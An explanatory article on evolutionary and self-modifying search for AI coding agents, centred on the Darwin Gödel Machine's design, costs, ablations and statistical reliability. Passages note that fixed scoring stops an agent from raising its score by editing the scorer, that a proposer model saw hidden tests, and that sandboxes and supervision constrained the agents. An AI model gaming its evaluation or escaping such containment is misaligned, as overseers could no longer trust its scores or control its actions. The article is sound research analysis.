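# Evolutionary and open-ended search for improving AI agents, compared with scaling compute

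## What is being evolved, and what does scaling compute mean?

Evolutionary search tries to improve AI agents through variation and selection. A search program makes many altered copies of an agent's code, runs each copy on test problems, and makes further copies from those that do well. Researchers have applied the method mostly to agents that write software, because a computer can check software automatically. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, in which the agents rewrite their own code. Some searches are open-ended, meaning they keep varied and even weak candidates because these may lead to later advances.

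Evolutionary search uses a lot of computation, which a developer could instead use to train a stronger model, let an existing model reason for longer, or run the unimproved agent many times on each problem. These options differ in what they change and when they use the computation.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which change during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. On its own, a model can only take in and produce text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. An agent is a model together with code that lets it do such things over many steps. The code sends the model a description of the task, extracts a command from the reply, such as one to run a test, executes it, adds the output to the text and calls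 the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the agent reaches a step limit.

The code around the model is the scaffold, sometimes called a harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. It divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic (the rules that determine which step comes next). An improvement can change θ or Σ. Changing the weights is slow and expensive, but it affects everything the model does. Changing the scaffold is quicker and easier to undo, but its benefit depends more on the context. Most evolutionary systems for agents change only Σ.

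Changing the scaffold can greatly improve an agent's performance even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks with an early scaffold built on document retrieval, and 28.3% with the best scaffold then available. Researchers who search over scaffolds are looking for gains like this tenfold one, which came from changing only the code around the model. But the early scaffold was crude and the model is now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a search could add to a competent scaffold around a strong model.

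### Two coding benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, one of two benchmarks that recur in this field, has 500 tasks. Each comes from a bug report or feature request that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives the text of the request and the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the files. The scorer then runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first group failed before the human programmers' fix and must now pass. The second group passed before the fix and must still pass, which guards against breaking something else. To assemble the set, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 tasks from the larger original benchmark. Their judgements ruled out 68.3%, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests.

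A SWE-bench score measures a model and its scaffold together. The main leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. SWE-bench also has a separate "Bash Only" view for comparing models.

Polyglot is a smaller-scale benchmark that covers several programming languages, including C++, Rust and Python. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used both Polyglot and SWE-bench in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They explain that a Polyglot task mainly requires writing a solution from scratch in one file, whereas a SWE-bench task may need edits in several. Polyglot's developer, Paul Gauthier, uses it chiefly to evaluate his own coding tool, Aider. The public Polyglot leaderboard lets an agent see the results of the real tests once and then try again. Zhang and colleagues count only the first try, so their figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

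SWE-bench Verified has since become a less reliable measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the best score at 80.9% and announced that the company had stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers had examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark. Every leading model the company probed could also reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks, which means that the models had been trained on them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. These problems probably matter less for experiments that hold the model fixed and change only the scaffold,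 since memorised solutions help the agent both before and after the change. But a new scaffold could still score higher partly by drawing out more of what the model had memorised.

### The evolutionary loop

The search starts from one or a few programs and repeats a loop of varying, testing and selecting. In each round, it picks a stored program, the parent, and makes a changed copy. It runs the copy to get a score, then determines whether to add the copy to the archive, the collection that supplies parents for later rounds. A program's lineage is its chain of ancestors.

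Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, long predates language models. It struggled because it made its changes at random. A small change to a line of code often breaks the program, whereas a small change to a number in a neural network usually changes its behaviour only slightly. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out that mutating code one character at a time allows a huge number of possible edits, nearly all of them useless. Most genetic programming therefore treats code as a tree or graph and inserts or swaps whole blocks, such as an if/else statement. A researcher must choose the available blocks beforehand, which limits what can evolve.

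In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random mutation with a language model. The model was small, with 300 million weights, and was trained on edits that programmers had made on GitHub, along with the short messages describing them. Given a program and a message such as "Changed parameters in make_walker function", it produces a plausible edit. To compare it with random mutation, the researchers planted up to five bugs in a short, correct function and counted how often a single mutation fixed them all. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed with each added bug. With five bugs, it failed in all 100,000 trials, while the language model could fix all five at once.

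Suppose a random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of fixing any one bug. The chance of making five independent fixes in the same step is then 1 in 10 billion. A model that has learned how programmers rename a variable makes the related changes together.

Lehman and colleagues then put the model inside an evolutionary loop to design simulated two-dimensional walking robots, a domain absent from its training. The loop used a method called MAP-Elites, which sorted robots into a grid of 1,728 cells by height, width and mass and kept the best walker in each cell. Each run tested 1,024,000 variants, and most runs filled nearly the whole grid starting from one mediocre hand-written program. The model did not need training on walking robots because it only had to propose sensible edits, and the simulator showed which ones helped.

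Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied the approach to open problems in mathematics with a system called FunSearch. One was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line in an n-dimensional grid where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. FunSearch evolves a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than asking the model for the points directly. A fixed program then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and the function's score is the size of the resulting set. For each new version, the prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, the weaker first, and the model writes the next in the sequence. Several populations, or islands, evolve separately to preserve variety. Periodically, the system clears the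 half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island. After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known.

AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor, also from Google DeepMind. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, needed millions of samples and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and benefits from stronger models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, and a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.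 Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes its regular use in designing the company's AI chips. It is also generally available to Google Cloud customers, according to a July 2026 update to the product announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

An evolutionary search can produce a good program while being inefficient and inventing little. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) reports on 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four such systems on mathematical and programming tasks. The most common edit adjusted a numerical setting, although edits to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the search. The winning program was a median of six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming, so most of the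 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it. Some of this waste is a normal part of exploring, but it should be counted in the compute the search uses.

### Evolving a program and evolving an agent

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for a program that solves one problem. The product is a solution, such as a cap set or a scheduling rule, and anyone can check it with the same evaluator that guided the search. Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that themselves search for a mathematical object within a time limit, and sometimes asked for one program that works at every problem size. In both cases, the evolved code still serves a problem that somebody specified in advance.

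Other systems use the same loop to search for an agent that solves many problems. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) names Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) as a system that moved the search from solutions to the code and workflow of agents. In ADAS, a meta agent proposes changes by writing new task agents, which solve the problems. Benchmark results guide its next proposals, but the meta agent itself never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine removes this division by having each agent edit its own scaffold.

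Agents are much harder to evaluate than mathematical constructions. A search can compute the size of a cap set exactly, but it can only estimate an agent's success rate by running the agent on a sample of tasks, with many model calls for each. An agent that solves 20% of a large pool of tasks will usually score between 12% and 28% on a random 100 of them. Agents are also meant to be used on new tasks, so they have to be judged on a held-out test, meaning tasks that played no part in the search or in choosing the winner. AlphaEvolve can stop when it finds a record-breaking construction, but an agent with a promising score still needs that test.

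### The Gödel machine

The hope of a program that improves itself with a guarantee goes back further than any of these systems. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, on the condition that it first proves the rewrite useful. The initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world, and the other searches systematically for pairs consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all future rewards:

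u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each time step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life. The machine performs a rewrite only after proving that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

The right-hand side covers continuing the search, which includes the possibility of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber derives from this that each rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms, provided they are consistent. The proof searcher can also be rewritten.

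Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine cannot make improvements whose value is unprovable. Schmidhuber does not consider this a serious problem, and he gives examples of improvements whose value might be easy to prove, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible drawbacks.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the practical obstacle to proving that a rewrite will help with the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether this seemingly obvious improvement helps depends on how the model was trained and on its tasks, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms stating how a network with billions of weights responds to an altered prompt, and what work its users will bring. Nobody has such axioms, and a stronger theorem prover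 would not supply them. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, describe a feasible Gödel machine as elusive until capable language-model agents arrived, and the successors they list include systems that test a rewrite instead of proving it useful. Testing makes self-modification practical, but a good result shows only that a rewrite did better on certain tasks. It does not guarantee that the rewrite will do better on others, or that a different rewrite would not have been a better choice.

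### Other uses for the same computation

"Scaling compute" can mean increasing training compute, which is the computation used to make a model, or inference compute, which is the computation used to run it.

| Use of computation | What changes | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | The weights | Once, before use |
| Longer reasoning | How much the model writes before it answers | On every problem |
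| More attempts | The number of answers to choose from | On every problem, in proportion to the number |
| Search over agents | The scaffold | Once, during the search, plus any extra cost of running the new scaffold |

Search over agents uses inference compute, but economically it resembles training, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over every later use. An evolved scaffold can also cost more to run than the original, for example if it makes several attempts at each task and compares them. In that case, part of the apparent gain from evolution comes from making more attempts.

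These options can also substitute for one another within a single search. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model inside AlphaEvolve. On a fairly simple problem about autocorrelation inequalities, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its price was roughly 15 times lower per input token and 30 times lower per output token. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model cost some 7 to 15 times less overall. Beating the best published result took only a few dollars' worth of model calls. On a harder problem, the construction of Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. More search can therefore make up for a weaker model on some problems but not on others. Each candidate also needs evaluator time, which in AlphaEvolve grows in proportion to the number of calls.

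### How far repeated attempts can go

Making more attempts is the simplest rival to evolution, and its arithmetic is short. Suppose an agent solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance of at least one correct answer is 20% with one attempt, 67.2% with five (1 − 0.8^5), and 98.8% with twenty (1 − 0.8^20). The increase requires no change to the agent's code.

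The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it on a benchmark average can be misleading. Suppose an agent solves a quarter of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average is also 20%, but twenty attempts per problem raise that only to 25%, because more attempts don't help when p is zero. A better scaffold or a stronger model might help with those problems.

A user who wants one working bug fix also needs a way to pick the correct answer out of the twenty. Choosing at random brings the success rate back to 20%. The standard remedy is best-of-N, which generates N independent answers and submits the one that scores best on the available test. Its value depends on that test. Suppose the test passes every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. With p = 0.2, an attempt is correct and passes with probability 0.2, and is wrong and passes with probability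 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so half of the answers that pass are wrong. Choosing at random among the passing answers gives a success rate of about 46% with five attempts and 50% with twenty, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

This difficulty doesn't arise for cap sets, because the evaluator is exact, but it is serious in software. The official tests of SWE-bench Verified are hidden from the agent, which has to rely on the project's existing tests or on tests it writes itself. Tests can also reject good answers. In one task that OpenAI examined, the official tests import a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Evolutionary search also selects candidates by test score, and its mistakes can last longer because a bad candidate may become the parent of many later ones, whereas best-of-N submits only one bad answer.

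## How does a Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite itself?

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits its own code, but it tests each edit on a benchmark instead of proving it useful. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI built it. One run produces 80 new agents, each a modified copy of an agent already in the archive. For each new agent, the system goes through the same steps:

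1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system checks that the child runs and can still edit code.
5. It scores the child on benchmark tasks and stores it in the archive.

A working child enters the archive even if it scores below its parent. Its score affects only how often the system picks it as a parent later.

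### The starting agent

The archive begins with a single agent, which Zhang and colleagues kept simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. In the SWE-bench experiments, its model is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), whose weights stay fixed. A short prompt gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and instructions for running the project's tests. At each step, the model chooses between two tools.

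The Bash tool runs commands in a Unix shell, so the agent can search files or run tests. It has no internet access, but it can use a local copy of common software packages. The edit tool has three commands, which show a file, create a new file, or replace the entire contents of an existing file. It cannot show or change only part of a file. To correct one line of a 1,000-line file, the model must write out all 1,000 lines, and it may alter some of the others by mistake. The agent can use shell commands to change part of a file instead, but they are awkward for longer edits.

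The agent is an ordinary Python project. In the code Zhang and colleagues released, coding_agent.py contains the starting agent's main program, and separate folders hold its tools and prompts. The agent can therefore work on its own code the same way it works on a SWE-bench project.

### Choosing a parent

The system picks parents at random, but favours agents that score well and have few children. Let α be the fraction of its test tasks that an agent solved, and n the number of its children that can still edit code. The system computes

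s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

w = s × h

An agent's probability of being picked is its weight w divided by the sum of the weights of all agents in the archive. The term s rises with the agent's score along an S-shaped curve and equals one half at a score of 50%. The term h is 1 for an agent with no working children, 1/2 for an agent with one, 1/3 for an agent with two, and so on. An agent with a perfect score cannot be picked.

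Suppose the archive holds three agents. The starting agent, A, solved 20% of its tasks and has one working child, B, which solved 40%. B also has one working child, C, which solved 35% and has no children yet.

| Agent | Score α | Working children n | s | h | w | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 7% |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 39% |
| C | 0.35 | 0 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.182 | 54% |

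C is the most likely parent, even though B scored higher, because the system has not yet built on C. Suppose it picks C and produces a working child, D, which solves 45% of its tasks. C's weight halves, and D enters the archive with a weight of 0.378. The probabilities become 4% for A, 21% for B, 15% for C and 60% for D. No eligible agent's probability falls to zero, so the search can always return to an old lineage.

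At low scores, the rule is much steeper than the rough proportionality to performance that Zhang and colleagues describe. Doubling the score from 20% to 40% multiplies s by 5.7, so an agent that scores 40% would need five working children before its weight fell below that of a childless agent that scores 20%. The curve flattens at high scores. Going from 80% to 90% raises s by only 3%, so the rule would hardly distinguish between good agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three best scores in the archive, so that the steep part of the curve moves up as the agents improve.

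Broken children do not count towards n, so the system does not penalize an agent for repeatedly failing to modify itself. It may continue to pick that agent.

The system selects two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, so that it can make several children in parallel. It can select the same agent more than once in each round.

### From a failed task to a new feature

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses the parent's test logs and proposes the next feature under a fixed prompt. Zhang and colleagues show this in their appendix, though in the main text they describe the parent as doing both itself. They chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, and they see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent do this itself.

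On SWE-bench, o1 receives the parent's code and the full record of a task the parent failed. The record includes the task description, the log of the attempt, the fix the parent submitted, the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. o1 summarises what the parent did, lists possible improvements, chooses one and suggests how to implement it. It then writes up the improvement as a GitHub issue, the format SWE-bench uses for its tasks. The parent receives only the suggested implementation and the issue.

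Although the search is automatic, the prompt also contains a good deal of human advice about building agents. Each change must improve coding in general rather than fix one project, and it must not introduce loops that might never end. It should also not force the model to use a particular tool, since the model is already good at choosing. For Polyglot, the researchers added detailed warnings about the format in which an agent must describe its tools to the model.

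o1 sees the hidden tests, so its proposals could in principle introduce answers to particular tasks into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this.

The parent then implements the feature with its own tools. If an earlier modification gave it a better way to edit files, it uses that to edit itself. This step uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both benchmarks, although OpenAI's o3-mini solves the test tasks in the Polyglot experiments.

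### Replacing a passage instead of a whole file

In one ancestor of the best SWE-bench agent, for example, the parent removed the command that overwrote whole files and added one called str_replace. The model now supplies an exact passage from the file and the text that should replace it. If the passage occurs exactly once, the tool replaces it and saves the file. Otherwise, the tool leaves the file unchanged and returns an error message.

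The passage to be replaced must be unique because a line such as "return None" may occur in a dozen functions, and a tool that replaced every copy would change eleven of them by mistake. If the passage is repeated, the command returns an error, and the model can try again with more of the surrounding code. The parent also wrote five tests for the new command, covering a successful replacement, a missing passage, a repeated passage, missing inputs and a file that doesn't exist.

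Another agent in the same run received a similar request for finer editing and implemented it differently. It kept the old command and added two modes, one that changed lines by number and one that replaced every occurrence of a given piece of text. Before saving a change made in either mode, the tool compared the new file with the old one and rejected the edit if, for instance, the first three lines had changed too much. That check could block a legitimate edit at the top of a file, where Python programs usually list the libraries they need.

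The agent with the more complicated tool scored 23.3%, and the one with str_replace scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that the same idea can succeed or fail depending on its implementation, so it helps to be able to try it more than once. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the editing tool, because the str_replace agent had already inherited a way to view selected lines of a file, which the other agent lacked. The scores also appear to come from different sets of tasks, since 23.3% is 14 out of 60 and 40.5% is 81 out of 200. The appendix also seems to have swapped the two agents' feature requests, because each request describes the other agent's code.

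The starting agent in *Hyperagents* has a str_replace command from the outset, so that system does not have to discover it.

### Testing in stages

Every child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit a project's code. A mistake in the main program or in the description of a tool can leave an agent unable to start or to change a file. Such an agent can neither solve tasks nor produce children, so the system discards it. Zhang and colleagues report that 41 of the 80 new agents in the SWE-bench run (51.3%) kept the ability to edit code.

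A child that passes attempts another 50 tasks, for a total of 60. If it solves more than 40% of these and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after seeing how much scores varied in preliminary runs. Polyglot has only two stages, and agents that solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks take a 50-task test.

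They put the cost of running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks at about $350, or nearly $6 per task. At that price, the stages cost roughly as follows:

| Total tasks attempted | Which agents get this far | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All new agents | $58 |
| 60 | Those that can still edit code | $350 |
| 200 | Those above 40% and in the archive's top two | $1,170 |

Running all 80 agents on 200 tasks would cost about $93,000. With staged testing, the 39 broken agents cost about $2,300, and the 41 working agents cost about $14,400 for their first 60 tasks. Each agent that goes on to 200 tasks adds about $820. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the whole run cost about $22,000, which fits these figures. The breakdown is approximate because a broken agent may make few model calls and better agents tend to cost more per task.

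Staged testing reduces the amount of testing but makes scores less reliable. If the 60 tasks were a random sample, an agent with a true success rate of 45% would solve 40% or fewer of them about one time in four, and would then not get the longer test. An agent that was lucky on the 60 tasks can get the longer test, which will probably lower its score. Staged testing therefore corrects overestimates better than underestimates. An unlucky agent stays in the archive and can still become a parent, but with a lower probability than its true success rate warrants.

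The tasks are also not a random sample. All 200 come from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and 153 come from one project, Django, a framework for building websites. The first 10 are all Django tasks. Half of the 50 tasks in the second stage are too, although those 50 follow a published subset designed to represent the full benchmark. Even so, the search mostly favors agents that are good at fixing Django.

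### What the agent cannot change

A parent may rewrite its prompts, its tools and the order in which it does things. The program that runs the search is a separate file, DGM_outer.py, and the agents do not modify it. Several parts of the system therefore stay the same throughout a run:

- the formula for choosing parents
- the rule for admitting agents to the archive
- the benchmark tasks, their scoring and the thresholds between stages
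- the model o1 and the prompt with which it proposes features
- the weights of the model inside the agent

Keeping the search procedure fixed is a large departure from the original Gödel machine, which could rewrite even the part that searched for proofs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this choice to limited computing resources and warn that evolving the procedure could require exponentially more compute. A change to the search procedure can be judged only by the agents that the search goes on to find. Trying ten formulas for choosing parents, with one full SWE-bench run for each, would cost about $220,000, and a single run might not be enough to tell a good formula from a lucky one.

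The researchers kept the model's weights fixed because training is expensive and would complicate the experiment, although an agent that can write any Python program could in principle write one that trains a new model.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues regard the fixed step that proposes features as a bottleneck, and their own system lets the agent edit the corresponding part. But keeping the scoring fixed prevents the agent from raising its score by editing the scoring without improving.

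The restrictions are also a safety measure. Each agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its access to the rest of the computer, and a time limit stops programs that run too long. Sakana AI's plain-language account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, adds that humans supervised the experiments and that the agents had strictly limited access to the web. The released code still carries a warning that programs written by the model could behave destructively, though overtly malicious behaviour is very unlikely.

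### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

The design assumes that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at modifying itself. Sakana AI presents this as a fact, while Zhang and colleagues call it a key assumption. It gives a reason to choose parents by their benchmark scores. It also gives a reason to expect progress to build on itself, because each improved agent should make better changes to the next one.

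An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. The parent receives a GitHub issue and a Python project, just as it does on SWE-bench, and has to make a change that works without breaking anything else. Being able to replace passages instead of whole files, for example, should help it as much with its own code as with Django's. A parent that codes more reliably should also produce fewer broken children.

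But some improvements raise the benchmark score without helping the agent edit itself. The best Polyglot agent gained code that identifies passed and failed tests in the output of several programming languages, including JavaScript and Rust. The agent itself is written in Python, so the JavaScript and Rust parts don't help it modify its own code. The Polyglot experiments also use o3-mini to solve the test tasks but Claude to make the modifications, so a new prompt or tool that suits o3-mini could raise an agent's score without helping Claude.

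Deciding what to change is also a different skill from making the change. A parent agent may become much better at implementing features, but o1 still chooses them, using the same prompt throughout the run. Better coding can therefore improve only the implementation, and the chosen feature may still be a poor idea.

The assumption is much less plausible outside programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes poetry. A change that improves its poems would not necessarily make it better at rewriting its own code, so choosing the agent that writes the best poems would be a poor way to find the best parent.

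Even within programming, the benchmark score that such systems use to choose parents seems to be a rough guide to how well an agent's descendants will do. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between the two.

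## What did the first Darwin Gödel Machine experiments find?

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 iterations on each benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the modifications and worked on the SWE-bench tasks. They used o3-mini for the Polyglot tasks to speed up the runs and avoid Claude's rate limits.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
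| Polyglot, tasks used in the search | 50 | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, whole benchmark | 225 | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The result on the full Polyglot benchmark is the more reliable of the two because it covers more tasks, most of which were not used in the search.

These results date from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 57.4% of 145 held-out Polyglot tasks before any search, using a simple scaffold that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. The retry makes this an easier test than the one above. The paper also cites a 2026 system that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. The original experiments are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they are still useful for comparing versions of the search that used the same models.

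### The winning lineage

Six modifications led from the starting agent to the best SWE-bench agent:

1. The agent checks its fix before submitting it. If the fix is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again, making up to three attempts.
2. It can view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file.
3. It can replace an exact passage with the str_replace command.
4. When the conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the last two.
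5. It produces up to three fixes, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model choose among them.
6. It shows the model its earlier fixes and their test results before each new attempt. A model now chooses between fixes only if they tie for the best test score.

The last two changes make the agent attempt every task three times, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The first change identifies test files mainly by whether their paths begin with "tests/" or "test_", so it can miss tests in nested folders.

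At iterations 4 and 56, the new agent in the best agent's lineage scored lower than its parent. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence for keeping weaker agents, because a search that built only on its best agent would have discarded both. Sakana AI makes the stronger claim that some weaker ancestors were instrumental in finding the features behind later breakthroughs.

Two drops in one lineage are weak evidence for either claim. An agent's score varies from one test to the next, and the system tests each agent only once. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the released logs and estimated that chance alone could give the difference between a parent's and a child's scores a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points. A small drop may therefore not mean the child was worse. Even if it was, the later improvements might have worked just as well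 on its parent. Running the search without weaker agents would be a better test of whether they help.

### Removing one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three altered versions:

| Version | Agent that writes the modification | Agent it modifies | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
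|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed meta agent | The starting agent | Any in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The parent | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | The parent | The best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

With a fixed meta agent, the starting agent writes every modification. If it gives a descendant a better editing tool, the descendant can use that tool on benchmark tasks, but the starting agent keeps editing with its original tool. The best score rose in the early iterations and then levelled off.

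Only 26 of the fixed meta agent's 80 children (32.5%) could still edit code, compared with 41 in the full system. Its lower score may therefore be partly due to having fewer working agents to choose from, rather than to each modification being less useful.

Without an archive, the system always modifies the latest agent that can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the best score barely rose, from 12 tasks out of 60 for the starting agent to 14 (23.3%), according to the logs. On Polyglot, it did not rise. Zhang and colleagues explain that a poor modification makes later improvements harder, because the system cannot go back to an earlier agent.

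But this version also stops selecting by score, so every working child replaces its parent, even if it does worse on the benchmark. The result is good evidence that an archive and selection help when used together, but cannot show that weaker agents are worth keeping. The greedy version is a better test of that, because it still selects by score but never builds on a weaker agent. It finished about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points below on Polyglot.

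### The approach behind the fixed meta agent

The fixed meta agent follows the approach of *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS). Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), who later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, tested this approach with an algorithm called Meta Agent Search. Its archive starts with agents that people designed. In each round, the meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design, writes it as a Python function and reviews it twice to make sure it is new. The system scores the new agent on a set of questions, lets the meta agent correct errors up to five times, and then adds the agent and its score to the archive.

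The meta agent used GPT-4, while the agents it wrote used the cheaper GPT-3.5. After 30 rounds, the best mathematics agent answered 53.4% of held-out questions correctly. The best hand-designed agent, which has several copies of the model debate the answer, scored 39.0%. In reading comprehension, the search raised the best score from 65.8 to 79.4 out of 100. On graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy only from 31.6% to 34.6%, a gain within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of these questions, in which case a better scaffold could not help much.

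As in the winning lineage above, some of the ideas that led to the best agent on a set of visual puzzles did not raise scores at first. That agent used several sources of feedback on its answers. The search had introduced them separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12, and they became useful when a later design combined them.

All these tests used questions that an agent answers in a single step, so they did not show whether the approach would work for an agent that edits software. Hu and colleagues pointed out that the meta agent is itself an agent, so the same kind of search could improve it. The Darwin Gödel Machine was a later attempt to do this.

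The ablation copies only one feature of ADAS, the fixed agent that writes the modifications. In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent sees the archive and invents whole designs, whereas in the ablation o1 still proposes a single feature, and the starting agent adds it to a parent that the system picks by the usual formula. The 39.0% is therefore not an estimate of how well ADAS would do on SWE-bench.

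### How much can so few runs show?

The logs that Zhang and colleagues released contain one run per benchmark for each of the full system, the version with a fixed meta agent and the version without an archive. The researchers report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs had a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Luck in the search is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points if the other versions vary equally little, but they might vary more, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. The gap between 38% and 28% is also only five tasks out of 50.

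On SWE-bench, there are no repeated runs, but the effects of individual modifications give some idea of how much luck could matter. For each working child, He compared its score with its parent's on the tasks both attempted. Out of 58 tasks, a typical modification in the full system fixed about 7 and broke about 6. The average change was +1.1 points in the full system, −0.7 with the fixed meta agent and +0.1 without an archive. With only 24 to 39 modifications in each run, none of these averages is clearly different from zero.

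Scores can still rise when the average modification has no effect, as long as some modifications help and the search builds on those. To estimate how much scores could rise this way, the reanalysis simulated each run with modifications whose true effects averaged zero. The simulation used the estimated spread of the effects, the share of children that worked, and the system's rules for selecting parents.

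| Version | Best score in the experiment | Median best score in simulations | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed meta agent | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The simulations nearly reproduce all three results without assuming that agents get better at modifying themselves. Because they use measurements from the same runs, they show only that selection could have produced the results, not that it did. They also suggest that a single run of the full system could easily finish 11 points higher or lower by luck. The SWE-bench gap between the full system and the fixed meta agent is therefore weak evidence for self-modification. The 27-point gap between the full system and the version without an archive is much harder to attribute to luck.

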